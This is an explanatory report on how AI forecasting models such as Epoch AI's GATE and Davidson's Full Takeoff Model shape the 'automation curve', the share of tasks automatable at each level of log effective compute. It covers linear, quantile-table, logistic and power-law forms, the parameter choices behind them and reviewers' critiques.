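# Automation curves over log effective compute: functional forms and what they imply for AI takeoff

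## What an automation curve is

An automation curve gives the share of tasks AI can perform at each level of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It is written f(E), where E is effective compute and f runs from 0, when AI can perform none of the tasks, to 1, when it can perform all of them. Economists and forecasters use these curves to model AI takeoff, the transition from AI that does a modest part of human work to AI that can do all of it. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff mainly as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%.

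An automation curve is an assumed relation between computing power and how much work it can automate. Forecasters have to assume this relation because they have decades of data on computing power but very little on how much work a given amount of it will automate. Thomas Kwa wrote a short forecasting model for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. His note on the model, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), lists this relation and how to measure progress in algorithms as two key uncertainties behind AI timelines.

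### Effective compute and its logarithm

Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The raw count leaves out algorithms, and better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites studies in *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI automation, in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute allows for this by multiplication:

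E = computation × algorithmic efficiency

If today's algorithms need half as many operations as the base year's, each FLOP today counts as two. Davidson takes 2020 as his base year and splits the computation term into dollars spent and FLOP per dollar. He measures effective compute in "2020-FLOP", the number of operations a developer would have needed to train the same system with 2020 algorithms.

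Nearly everyone then takes the logarithm of effective compute. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor tends to grow by a steady percentage a year, so the logarithm of the product rises at a steady pace. In a worked example, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has spending growing at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 110%, or about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, about 2.3 units of natural logarithm. As long as growth is steady, distance along the log axis converts into time. If some weaker AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10^36, the distance is six OOMs, which takes about 13 years at this rate.

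The range of compute is wide enough to require a log scale anyway. Davidson put the largest training run of his day at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and his median guess for full cognitive automation at 10^36. On an ordinary axis, the last factor of ten would fill nine tenths of the page. Research on scaling laws, the regularities that link an AI system's performance to the compute behind it, also encourages people to think about how much performance improves each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. The automation curve has to specify how many tasks each such multiplication unlocks, which may not be the same number each time.

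Running a trained system for longer can partly replace a larger training run. In an example in *GATE*, using 100 times as much compute at run time has the same effect as ten times as much training compute, so AI's position moves one OOM to the right on the log axis. The substitution works only over a few OOMs, and Epoch AI treats it as a bounded bonus on top of training compute.

Two papers in this literature put something other than effective compute, as this report uses the term, on the horizontal axis. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computation a machine needs to execute them, and its "automation index" rises through that ranking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert, and uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of automated research labour that a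 stock of chips supplies. Their curves can be converted to curves over log effective compute in this report's sense if the quantity on their axis grows as some power of it. This is an additional assumption, though a fairly natural one.

### Tasks on a line

All tasks lie on a line of length 1, ordered from the easiest for machines on the left to the hardest on the right. Each task has a threshold, the effective compute at which AI becomes able to perform it. At effective compute E, AI can perform every task whose threshold is at or below E, and the automation curve, f(E), is the length of line those tasks take up.

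This is the definition of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a population at or below each value. Here the population is tasks and the value is the threshold, so choosing an automation curve means choosing a distribution of task difficulty. A modeller who draws a straight line in log compute assumes that as many tasks have thresholds between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP as between 10^33 and 10^34, and the line is only as plausible as that assumption. The inverse function, f⁻¹(i), gives the threshold of the task at position i, which *GATE* uses to work out how much compute each task takes to run.

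Models measure the "share of tasks" in different units. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so half of tasks means half of the pay for cognitive work. Tadepalli weights tasks by working hours and covers only AI research. The tasks are small. Those in Korinek and Suh are much smaller than the entries in a job description; teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions.

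Automation curves draw on an image from Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which describes human competence as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance is water slowly flooding the land, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within about half a century. Height stands for difficulty to machines, which can differ greatly from difficulty to people (multiplying two large numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a chip). Davidson adapts the image by making the area of each patch proportional to its economic value. Then f(E) is the fraction of the land under water when the water level is E, and Davidson calls the rise in E that takes this fraction from 20% to 100% the FLOP gap.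 Moravec's image does not specify the terrain, however, and f would have a different shape for gentle hills than for a plain with one tall spire.

As a toy example, suppose a laboratory's work consists of ten tasks of equal weight, with thresholds at 10^25, 10^26, 10^27, 10^27, 10^28, 10^28, 10^29, 10^30, 10^31 and 10^34 FLOP. The fourth column below gives the share of the remaining human tasks that each step automates. The last column is explained later.

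| Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks newly automatable | f | Proportion of remaining tasks cleared | 1/(1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 | 10% | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1.1 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 20% | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1.25 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 40% | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1.7 |
| 10^28 | 2 | 60% | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2.5 |
| 10^29 | 1 | 70% | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3.3 |
| 10^30 | 1 | 80% | 1 of 3 (33%) | 5 |
| 10^31 | 1 | 90% | 1 of 2 (50%) | 10 |
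| 10^32 | 0 | 90% | 0 of 1 | 10 |
| 10^33 | 0 | 90% | 0 of 1 | 10 |
| 10^34 | 1 | 100% | 1 of 1 (100%) | no limit |

With ten tasks the curve is a staircase, and with very many small tasks it becomes smooth. If a second laboratory has the same first nine thresholds, up to 10^31, but its last is 10^32 instead of 10^34, nobody could tell the two laboratories apart from the first nine tasks they automate. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, the first laboratory then waits about six years to automate its final task, and the second waits about two.

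### Slope and clearance rate

The slope of the curve, f′, is the share of all tasks that becomes automatable per unit of log compute. It equals the density of thresholds at that level of compute, or in Moravec's terms, the area of land at the current waterline.

The second is the clearance rate, f′/(1 − f), which divides the slope by the share of tasks that only humans can still do. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. In a study of lifetimes, it is the death rate among those still alive. In the table, the steps to 10^25 and 10^31 each add one task, so the slope is the same, but the step to 10^25 clears a tenth of the remaining tasks and the step to 10^31 clears half.

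The clearance rate matters because of what people do when AI takes over part of their work. Suppose the tasks are complementary, meaning that they cannot easily replace one another, and take the extreme case in which the slowest task sets the pace for everything. A hundred researchers spread over the ten tasks put ten people on each. Once AI can perform five of the tasks, the hundred move to the other five, with twenty on each, and if AI keeps up on its own five the laboratory's output doubles. In general L workers supply L/(1 − f) to each remaining task, and output rises by a factor of

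1/(1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed for computers in 1967. However much engineers speed up one part of a program, the rest limits the overall gain. METR's note uses the law in this form, assuming that once AI can perform a task, it is so much faster than people that the task is never a bottleneck.

Going from 0% to 50% automation doubles output, as does going from 98% to 99%, which takes the multiplier from 50 to 100. An extra percentage point raises output by about 2% in the middle of the curve and by 100% at 98%. The logarithm of the multiplier is −ln(1 − f), so its derivative with respect to log compute is f′/(1 − f), the clearance rate. As long as human labour is the bottleneck, this rate is the proportional growth in output per unit of log compute. At a steady clearance rate of 0.3, each OOM of compute halves the unautomated share and doubles output.

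The formula depends on some generous conditions, the first being that AI labour is plentiful. In Tadepalli's model, if the available AI labour is worth nine times the human workforce, total output can never exceed ten times what the humans produce alone. If tasks are perfectly complementary, output reaches that cap at 90% automation, and further automation adds nothing until the supply of AI labour grows. Korinek and Suh derive the same kind of cap for a whole economy. With ten units of capital to one of labour, automation stops raising output once 10 in 11 tasks are automatable, when output is eleven times its original level.

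The effect of automation on output also depends on whether workers can move between tasks. *GATE* offers a setting in which each person is trained for a single task and either stays with it or leaves the workforce. If tasks were perfect complements and workers couldn't move, automation would not raise output until the last task was automated.

Assuming perfect complementarity, by contrast, tends to understate the gain. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another. It is 0 when they cannot and below 1 when they are complements. Tadepalli shows that with unlimited AI labour the ceiling on research output is L(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0 this is L/(1 − f) again. At σ = 0.61, a value he takes from GATE, halving the share of tasks not yet automated raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Using 1/(1 − f) therefore means making a cautious assumption about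 substitution, as Kwa intended in his model, but optimistic assumptions about the supply of AI labour and the mobility of people.

### Shared assumptions and the four families

The models all use a fixed list of tasks. *GATE* acknowledges that this is a simplification, since automation may create new tasks, while Korinek and Suh defend it by arguing that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. The models also assume a single ordering of difficulty, so AI that can perform one task can perform every easier one. The curve describes which tasks AI could perform, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Davidson, for example, counts a task as automatable once firms could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of adjustment.

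Modellers have used four kinds of curve. GATE uses a straight line in log compute, which spreads the thresholds evenly between a lower and an upper limit. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model converts a table of the compute needed for given percentages of tasks into discrete steps. The AI Futures Model (a detailed forecast of AI research automation) and Kwa's simplification of it for METR use a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the log odds of automation rise linearly with log compute. Tadepalli uses a power-law tail, as do Korinek and Suh in one of their scenarios. On this curve, each doubling of the quantity on the horizontal axis removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some always remain.

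## The straight line in log compute used by GATE

GATE, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, runs as a loop. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The automation curve is the middle link. With logarithms to base 10, *GATE* gives it in three pieces:

f(E) = f_init, for E up to T/10^Δ

f(E) = f_init + (1 − f_init) × [log E − log(T/10^Δ)] / Δ, for E between T/10^Δ and T

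f(E) = 1, for E above T

Here f_init is the share of tasks that machines can already perform when the simulation starts, and T is the effective compute at which AI can perform all of them. Δ is the FLOP gap, a concept Epoch AI took from Davidson. In this formula, it is the number of OOMs over which the curve rises from f_init to 1. The curve is flat at f_init until compute reaches T/10^Δ, then rises in a straight line against log compute until it reaches 1 at T, where it stays.

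Suppose f_init is 10%, T is 10^33 FLOP and Δ is 4. AI can perform 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches 10^29 FLOP, then 32.5% at 10^30, 55% at 10^31, 77.5% at 10^32 and 100% at 10^33. Each tenfold increase in effective compute over this range adds 22.5 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 6.8. A developer whose AI can perform 90% of tasks needs only 2.8 times as much effective compute to reach 100%.

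In the example, a tenth of tasks have no training requirement, and the thresholds of the other nine tenths are spread evenly over log compute between 10^29 and 10^33 (a log-uniform distribution). Within that range, the share of these harder tasks with thresholds below E is (log E − 29)/4. Multiplying this share by nine tenths and adding the tenth that machines could do from the start gives the straight line in the middle piece of the formula. The density of thresholds per FLOP is proportional to 1/E, so one extra FLOP at 10^29 automates 10,000 times as large a share of tasks as one extra FLOP at 10^33.

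The distribution also ends abruptly at T. If thresholds were drawn from a log-uniform distribution, we would be very unlikely to see a case like the previous section's toy laboratory, where nine tasks were automated by 10^31 FLOP and the tenth only at 10^34.

The curve f is "piecewise linear in log compute", as Epoch AI writes in its online documentation for the model. It has no jumps, but it has two corners. Its slope changes from zero to (1 − f_init)/Δ at T/10^Δ and back to zero at T. These corners mean that f is not smooth in the mathematical sense, although Epoch AI introduces it as "a smooth function of effective compute".

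GATE's automation curve is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again, so it roughly resembles an S. In a podcast episode about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economist Seth Benzell, speaking with fellow economist Andrey Fradkin, describes the curve as a sigmoid that Epoch AI simply posited. On a true sigmoid, the slope builds up gradually, peaks in the middle and tails off, so the last tenth of tasks takes many more OOMs than a tenth from the middle. On the line in the example, every tenth above the starting level takes 0.44 OOMs. Benzell also complains that nothing in particular justifies the shape, which is equally true of a straight line.

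### Where the parameters come from

GATE has a single planner who makes all investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time. If AI could do no tasks at the start, running it would be worth nothing, and the planner would have no use for compute that the real economy does buy. Letting AI do some share of tasks from the start avoids this.

Epoch AI sets f_init to the value at which the planner would spend the same share of output on compute as the real economy does. It holds the other parameters at their defaults, including how easily tasks substitute for one another and how much compute a machine needs to replace a worker. Compute's share of world output rose from nothing to about 0.1% by the 2000s, which under GATE's assumptions implies that machines can perform about 10% of tasks. Epoch AI also cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that automation and related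 changes shifted the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. GATE allows f_init to range from 5% to 20%.

The paper explains its 10% value for f_init only loosely. The main text describes the calibration target as today's ratio of compute spending to output, while the appendix uses a figure for the 2000s. The resulting value also depends on how much compute it takes to replace a worker on the easiest task, which Epoch AI allows to vary by four OOMs. Benzell counts the 10% among the paper's "funny numbers" and says he has no idea where it comes from. However, f_init has little influence on the slope. With the other defaults in place, raising it from 5% to 20% lowers the slope from 16.0 to 13.5 percentage points per OOM.

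T matters far more. Its default is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI took both from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, which she based on biological comparisons such as the computation done by the human brain or by evolution. GATE applies T to all economically useful work, including physical work, and Epoch AI says the model leaves out bottlenecks specific to certain tasks, such as the need for robots.

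Users set Δ as a fraction of the distance, in OOMs, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) and T. The default fraction is 0.55 in the documentation and in the paper's table of parameters, but 0.52 in the paper's accompanying text. The table below shows what several settings imply when f_init is 10%.

| Setting | Δ (OOMs) | Line starts at (FLOP) | Percentage points per OOM |
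|---|---|---|---|
| Default: T = 10^36.5, fraction 0.55 | 5.9 | 10^30.6 | 15.2 |
| Lowest fraction, 0.4 | 4.3 | 10^32.2 | 20.8 |
| Highest fraction, 0.8 | 8.6 | 10^27.9 | 10.4 |
| Lowest T, 10^33 | 4.0 | 10^29.0 | 22.4 |
| Highest T, 10^41 | 8.4 | 10^32.6 | 10.7 |

The last two rows show that, because Δ is set as a fraction, raising T also makes the ramp longer and gentler. A user might raise T because they think full automation is harder than the default value implies. If they also think it will come abruptly, they have to lower the fraction too.

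Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the fraction. The default is based on studies that predict substantial automation within a decade. On current trends, training compute grows by about 5 OOMs in a decade, which would bring the largest training run to roughly 10^30.5 FLOP and leave 6 of the 11 OOMs remaining. For the upper end of the range, Epoch AI assumes that new automation begins after only 2 more OOMs, leaving 9 of 11.

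For the lower end, Epoch AI supposes that 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, because several AI researchers expect rapid gains from fairly small increases in compute. It doubles this to 4 OOMs for the whole economy and divides by 11, which gives about 0.4. The doubling is valid only if the second half of tasks takes as many OOMs as the first, which is what the straight line assumes. On a curve with a long tail, the same guess about the first half would imply a much wider gap.

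The definition also has a small inconsistency. The formula for the fraction measures the gap from 20% automation to 100%, but the equation for f starts at f_init, normally 10%. If the gap from 20% to 100% were 5.9 OOMs, the full line from 10% would be 6.7 OOMs long, and each OOM would automate 13.5 percentage points instead of 15.2. A footnote in *GATE* allows users to think of the starting point as either 10% or 20%.

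### Running cost and the blurred edge of automation

The E in the formula is the compute of the largest training run, C_T, multiplied by a bonus for running the model longer. By default, developers can use up to 10^5 times as much compute to run a task. Every two OOMs of extra running compute count as one OOM of training compute, so the full increase counts as 2.5 OOMs of training. Automation therefore starts sooner than you would expect from the table. In the default case the line starts at 10^30.6, but the largest training run only has to reach about 10^28.1, which is 2.4 OOMs above its 2025 size. At the trend of 5 OOMs a decade, that takes about five years, half the decade in Epoch AI's argument for the default.

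The bonus has a price, and the automation curve sets that price too. GATE needs to know how much compute it takes to run enough AI to match one human worker on the task at position i. Epoch AI calls this amount of AI labour a digital worker. Its running cost, in effective FLOP per year, is

R_i = max(1, f⁻¹(i)/C_T)^m × 10^(γ0 + γ1 × i)

The right-hand factor is the minimum compute for a task. With the defaults γ0 = 15 and γ1 = 9, it rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the low figure on early software that read printed characters at about 20 a second. It based the high figure on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. It then raised that by one to two OOMs because the brain is very efficient.

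The left-hand factor is a penalty for using a system whose training falls short of the task's threshold, f⁻¹(i). If the largest training run has passed the threshold, the factor is 1. If training falls short by a factor of ten, the penalty is 10^m, which is 100 at the default m = 2. If it falls short by more than 2.5 orders of magnitude, no amount of extra running compute can compensate, and only humans can perform the task.

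The table uses the earlier example, a line from 10^29 to 10^33, with a largest training run of 10^30 FLOP. The last column gives the number of digital workers that developers could run on a single task if they devoted to it all the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 10^28 FLOP a year.

| Position of the task | Threshold (FLOP) | Penalty | Cost of one digital worker (FLOP/year) | Digital workers from 10^28 FLOP/year |
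|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 10^30 | none | 10^17.9 | 12 billion |
| 55% | 10^31 | 100 | 10^22.0 | 1.1 million |
| 77.5% | 10^32 | 10,000 | 10^26.0 | about 100 |
| 88.75% | 10^32.5 | 100,000 | 10^28.0 | 1 |
| 100% | 10^33 | out of reach | n/a | 0 |

By GATE's definition, AI can now perform 88.75% of tasks, but on the hardest of these a single digital worker would use up the entire 2025 compute supply. A developer able to train at 10^30 FLOP would presumably have more compute than that, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same. The planner allocates the compute, and will leave a task to people if automating it takes this much. The apparently sharp edge in the automation curve is therefore a wide band of tasks that AI can do, but with steeply rising amounts of compute. The band covers 2.5 OOMs of the line, which is 56 percentage points here and 38 at the default settings.

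Inside the band, moving 22.5 points towards the harder tasks multiplies the runtime compute needed by about 10,000, compared with about 100 for the same move among easier tasks. These requirements fall quickly as training grows. If the largest run rises from 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP, the tasks at 55% and 77.5% each need 100 times less runtime compute. The task at 55% then has no penalty, and the task at 77.5% still has a penalty of 100. The hardest task becomes possible to automate, with a penalty of 10,000.

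These figures depend on the curve being straight. In the example, the last tenth of tasks spans 0.44 OOMs, so the penalty grows by a factor of about 8 across that tenth. If the last tenth spanned 2 OOMs, the penalty would grow by a factor of 10,000. Replacing the line with a longer-tailed curve therefore delays the last tasks and also makes them much more expensive to run when they first become feasible.

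### Investors who are unsure of the curve

By default, the planner knows the entire curve in advance, including that AI will be able to perform every task at T. It therefore spends heavily long before most of the automation arrives. With the default parameters, the model immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* gives this as an example of the model's unrealistic predictions.

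An optional add-on makes the planner uncertain about the automation curve. Users specify a set of possible curves, five by default, and a probability for each. All of them follow the same straight line at first, but each levels off at its own ceiling, which is the largest share of tasks AI could ever perform if that curve is correct. Only one curve reaches 100%. The planner chooses investments that maximise expected welfare across the set. Whenever automation rises above a curve's ceiling, the planner discards that curve and revises the probabilities of the others.

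In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches all tasks. When automation passes the halfway mark, the first possibility is ruled out. The documentation splits its 50% equally between the other two, which leaves investors 55% confident in the 80% ceiling and 45% confident in full automation. The paper instead uses the standard rule from probability theory, which scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion and would give 60% and 40%. Under either rule, investors become certain of full automation once AI can perform more than 80% of tasks.

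Uncertainty of this kind makes the planner invest less or later, since money spent on reaching the far end of the line may be wasted. But investors are uncertain only about where the line ends, not about how steep it is, whether it bends, or how far away T is. Epoch AI limits the uncertainty in this way because investors in the model observe the automated share without error. The first observation would rule out any curve with a different slope, leaving only curves that match the true one up to their ceilings. Real investors have no such measurements, and someone watching AI in the early stages could not tell a straight line from the lower half of an S-curve.

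Investors' beliefs also don't affect which curve is true. The true curve is always the most optimistic one in the set, so in the documentation's example automation reaches 100% even though investors initially gave this a one in five chance. Users who think some tasks will never be automated can instead make 80% the highest ceiling in the set. Epoch AI reports that the model generally behaves much the same up to that ceiling, provided it is high enough.

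### The case for the straight line, and its reviewers

Epoch AI chose the straight line "for tractability" and says the framework can accommodate any function from compute to automation. Its stated conditions for the inverse curve narrow this slightly, because the function must never fall as compute rises and must reach its highest value. Logistic curves and power-law tails approach 100% but never reach it, so using them in GATE would require cutting them off somewhere or treating the hardest tasks as needing infinite compute.

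GATE's numerical solver also sets some practical limits. It searches for the best plan in one-year steps and allocates digital workers over a grid of only 20 points along the line of tasks. Epoch AI warns that setting Δ below its recommended range can make automation "jumpy". For instance, if compute grows by an OOM in a year and Δ is 1, all the remaining automation happens in a single step. A function with a very steep section would presumably cause the same problem. In its guide to the online model, Epoch AI advises users to change the parameters slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether the solver has gone wrong. It also describes the model's outputs as forecasts conditional on the functional forms and parameter values used, not as its own predictions.

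The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper in a long report that Epoch AI published. He recommends publication and is relaxed about assumptions like this one, writing that functional forms give economists "a starting point to argue about". He doesn't object to the straight line, but he does say that the paper leaves some of its choices unexplained. His main example is the cost of expanding capital quickly.

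Golub does question the curve's second use, in the trade-off between training and running compute. In GATE, a larger training run reduces the compute needed to run hard tasks. Golub points out that the largest models generally have the highest prices per token (the unit of text in which AI companies bill), and he asks what offsets this. Perhaps a larger model needs fewer tokens because it solves a problem more directly, or perhaps high prices mostly reflect companies recovering their training costs. He wants Epoch AI to write out the relationship explicitly. The published paper gives the formula for R_i and cites research on how far running compute can replace training, but the minimum running compute in that formula depends only on the task, not on the model's size. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that a large model may be wastefully powerful for simple tasks, but sets this aside because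 it expects the effect to be small.

Golub's strongest criticism is that GATE uses one fixed number for how well tasks substitute for one another, whereas he expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves. He cites work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025) and gives the example of AI that begins by doing routine work for experts and later supervises or replaces them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold under such a change. GATE acknowledges in its limitations section that the real pattern is likely to be richer and to change over time, and cites the same work, but the model keeps the fixed number. Substitution between tasks matters for the automation curve because the value of automating the last few tasks depends heavily on how badly the economy needs them. Golub also asks for a fuller discussion of new tasks, which could add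 to the human share of work while automation reduces it.

Epoch AI also warns that a single horizontal axis may not suit all kinds of progress. A technique that makes AI cheaper to run may not let it perform any new tasks, while a new design may make new tasks possible without saving much compute. GATE treats both as increases in effective compute along the same line. Epoch AI also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The default line begins near the top of that range. Better algorithms could raise effective compute above the range while raw compute stays below it, but Epoch AI acknowledges that tasks could become automatable earlier or later than a single axis implies.

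Of the critics, Benzell addresses the curve most directly. He thinks Epoch AI modelled the supply of compute in more detail than it needed to and gave too little thought to how compute turns into automated work. He calls this the essential question and says the rest of the model can hardly satisfy without a good answer to it. Epoch AI's experience with the model supports him on the question's importance. Its documentation lists T and the gap fraction among the parameters that matter most, along with the returns to hardware and software research, and Epoch AI plans a sensitivity analysis. However, changing T or the gap fraction only shifts or tilts the line, so a user who suspects that the last tenth of tasks is much harder than the rest has to replace the function.

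## Quantile tables and discrete steps in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model defines its automation curve with a table of quantiles, which are the levels of effective compute at which AI can perform a few chosen shares of tasks, such as 20% or 50%. The model fills in the rest of the curve, and users can change its shape just by editing the table.

Davidson chooses two of the numbers directly. The first is the compute needed for full automation, which he puts at 10^36 FLOP as a best guess. He added one OOM to Cotra's median for transformative AI because he thinks AI that can do every cognitive task will be harder to build. The second is the FLOP gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. His best guess is 4 OOMs, which puts the 20% threshold at 10^32 FLOP. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff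 Speeds*, Davidson (2023) rejects 5% because a few one-off successes such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50% because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

For the other shares, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* mentions only "a pretty hacky method". The model's code divides the gap into seven equal parts, places each point a fixed number of parts below full automation, and connects the points with straight lines in log compute. With a gap of 4 OOMs, each part is 0.57 OOMs.

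| Share of tasks | Parts below full automation | Effective compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Percentage points per OOM since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 10^30.0 | n/a |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32.0 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 | 17.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10^36.0 | 21.9 |

The curve bends upwards, so each OOM automates at least as many tasks as the one before. Most of the bend is near the bottom. Between 20% and 100%, the curve is never more than about 4 percentage points below a straight line, so GATE's shape would fit nearly as well there. The hardest tasks are the most closely spaced. Automating the first tenth of tasks takes 1.1 OOMs, a 14-fold increase in compute, while automating the last tenth takes 0.46 OOMs, less than a threefold increase.

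Davidson left open whether this is right. His list of appendices still to write includes one on the shape of the distribution, with the note "maybe there's a tail of tasks?" He also says that small changes to the intermediate points make little difference to his results. But a user can make larger changes without altering the gap. For example, a user could keep 20% at 10^32 and 100% at 10^36, but put 50% at 10^32.8 and add a point for 90% at 10^34. The gap would still be 4 OOMs, but at 10^34 FLOP AI could perform 90% of tasks instead of 56%. The main advantage of a table is that it can represent a straight line, an S-curve or a long tail. Readers can also see which numbers produce the shape.

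The code limits that freedom by tying every point to the gap. Suppose a user decides that full automation needs 10^39 FLOP, but still thinks 20% needs 10^32. The gap is now 7 OOMs, each part is a whole OOM, and the threshold for 5% falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks has therefore lowered it for the easiest ones. Investors in the model start spending heavily once AI can perform about 6% of tasks, which happens about two and a half years sooner with these settings. The link has some logic, since tasks that are widely spread above 20% may be widely spread below it too. But that is a separate judgement, and users could make it for themselves if the lower points were set as fractions of the 20% threshold.

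Each task also has a running requirement, and it counts as fully automated only when developers have enough compute to replace everyone doing it. Davidson's central estimate is 10^17 FLOP per second for AI that can do all tasks and 10^15 for AI that can do 20% of them. This spread is 2 OOMs, compared with 4 for training requirements, partly because a tenfold rise in running compute typically goes with a hundredfold rise in training compute. Training on longer tasks also increases training compute but not running compute. For AI research, he finds that running compute limits automation only if full automation requires very little training compute.

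### How Davidson sized the gap

Davidson ranks the gap as the model's second most important and uncertain input, after the compute needed for full automation. He scores eight considerations from 1 to 5 and calls his conclusions "very tentative".

| Consideration | Davidson's reading (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Upper limit on the gap | 5 |
| What AI could do in 2022 | Limits where the gap can start | 3 |
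| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between domains | More than 3, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2 to 3, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller gap | 4 |

The first two only set limits. Full automation at 10^36 FLOP would be about 12 OOMs beyond the largest training run of mid-2022, so the gap can't be wider than that. Davidson also thought AI was nowhere near able to do 20% of tasks, and put the start of the gap above 10^27 FLOP and probably above 10^28. As a rough check, he supposed that AI could already do 1% of tasks and that each doubling of its economic value would take another OOM, in which case getting from 1% to 20% would take more than 4 OOMs. His default table allows only 1.9 OOMs for this,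 so by his own estimate the bottom of the curve may be too steep.

Horizon length, another concept from Cotra's work, is how much data a system must process to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. If that takes a second of work for some tasks and a year for others, the year-long tasks need about 30 million times as much training, or 7.5 OOMs more. Davidson expects a smaller difference, closer to ten seconds for some tasks and a month for others, which gives about 5 OOMs. He gives horizon length little weight because he isn't sure the concept is useful.

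The evidence on different domains comes mostly from language models. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how successors to GPT-3 would score on a range of benchmarks. In his extrapolation, the first benchmark passed 90% about 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. Davidson lowers this to 3 OOMs because developers had since found more efficient ways to scale up training. He then adds 2 OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are roughly the right difficulty for current models, whereas the difficulty of paid work varies much more. Systems that learn by trial and error also seem to need far more compute. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, is about the same size as GPT-1 but took about 4 OOMs more compute to train.

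Davidson looks at how much AI improves within a single domain as compute grows. GPT-3 used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size, or 5 OOMs, would take AI from performing 20% of language tasks to all of them. With better scaling methods, the total would be 4 OOMs. In the board game Go, AI needed only 1 to 3 OOMs to go from intermediate amateur level to the level of the best human.

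The brain comparisons give the smallest numbers. From studies of brain size, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a model ten times larger takes about 24 such increases, worth roughly 110 points, and about 100 times as much training compute. Going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would then take 2 OOMs. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives 1 to 2 OOMs, and comparing humans with rats gives 4 to 6 if rats selected for the purpose could do a fifth of cognitive work, which Davidson says is "not crazy" to him.

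His overall best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, and neither 1 nor 8 would surprise him. He says he based this partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of the table. The five best guesses or lower bounds in the table, with 2.5 for human brains, average 4.2 before adjusting for the practical barriers, which lower the figure. With a gap of 8 OOMs, the interpolation rule puts the 5% threshold at about 10^25.1 FLOP. The largest training run had already passed that by the start of 2025, even without counting better algorithms.

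Davidson's estimate of the gap also depends on how hard full automation is. He expects 2 to 3 OOMs if it takes only 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it takes 10^38 or more. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes simulations that run the model 10,000 times with different parameter values. The median gap in these runs is about 3.3 OOMs, because low requirements for full automation leave no room for a large gap.

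### A reviewer's objections

Davidson published a long review of his work, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer thinks Davidson mixes up different kinds of evidence. The gap depends on how tasks differ from one another (the heights in Moravec's landscape), and the reviewer doubts that progress within one task is evidence of how they differ. AI had already passed the best humans at some tasks while barely starting on others. The full range of Go players is particularly misleading, since only the very best can make a living from the game.

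Davidson concedes much of this. He notes that starting just below professional level would cut the Go estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs, and that results from one domain understate the gap. He still gives this evidence a weight of 3. Removing it would make little difference, because the remaining figures average 4.0.

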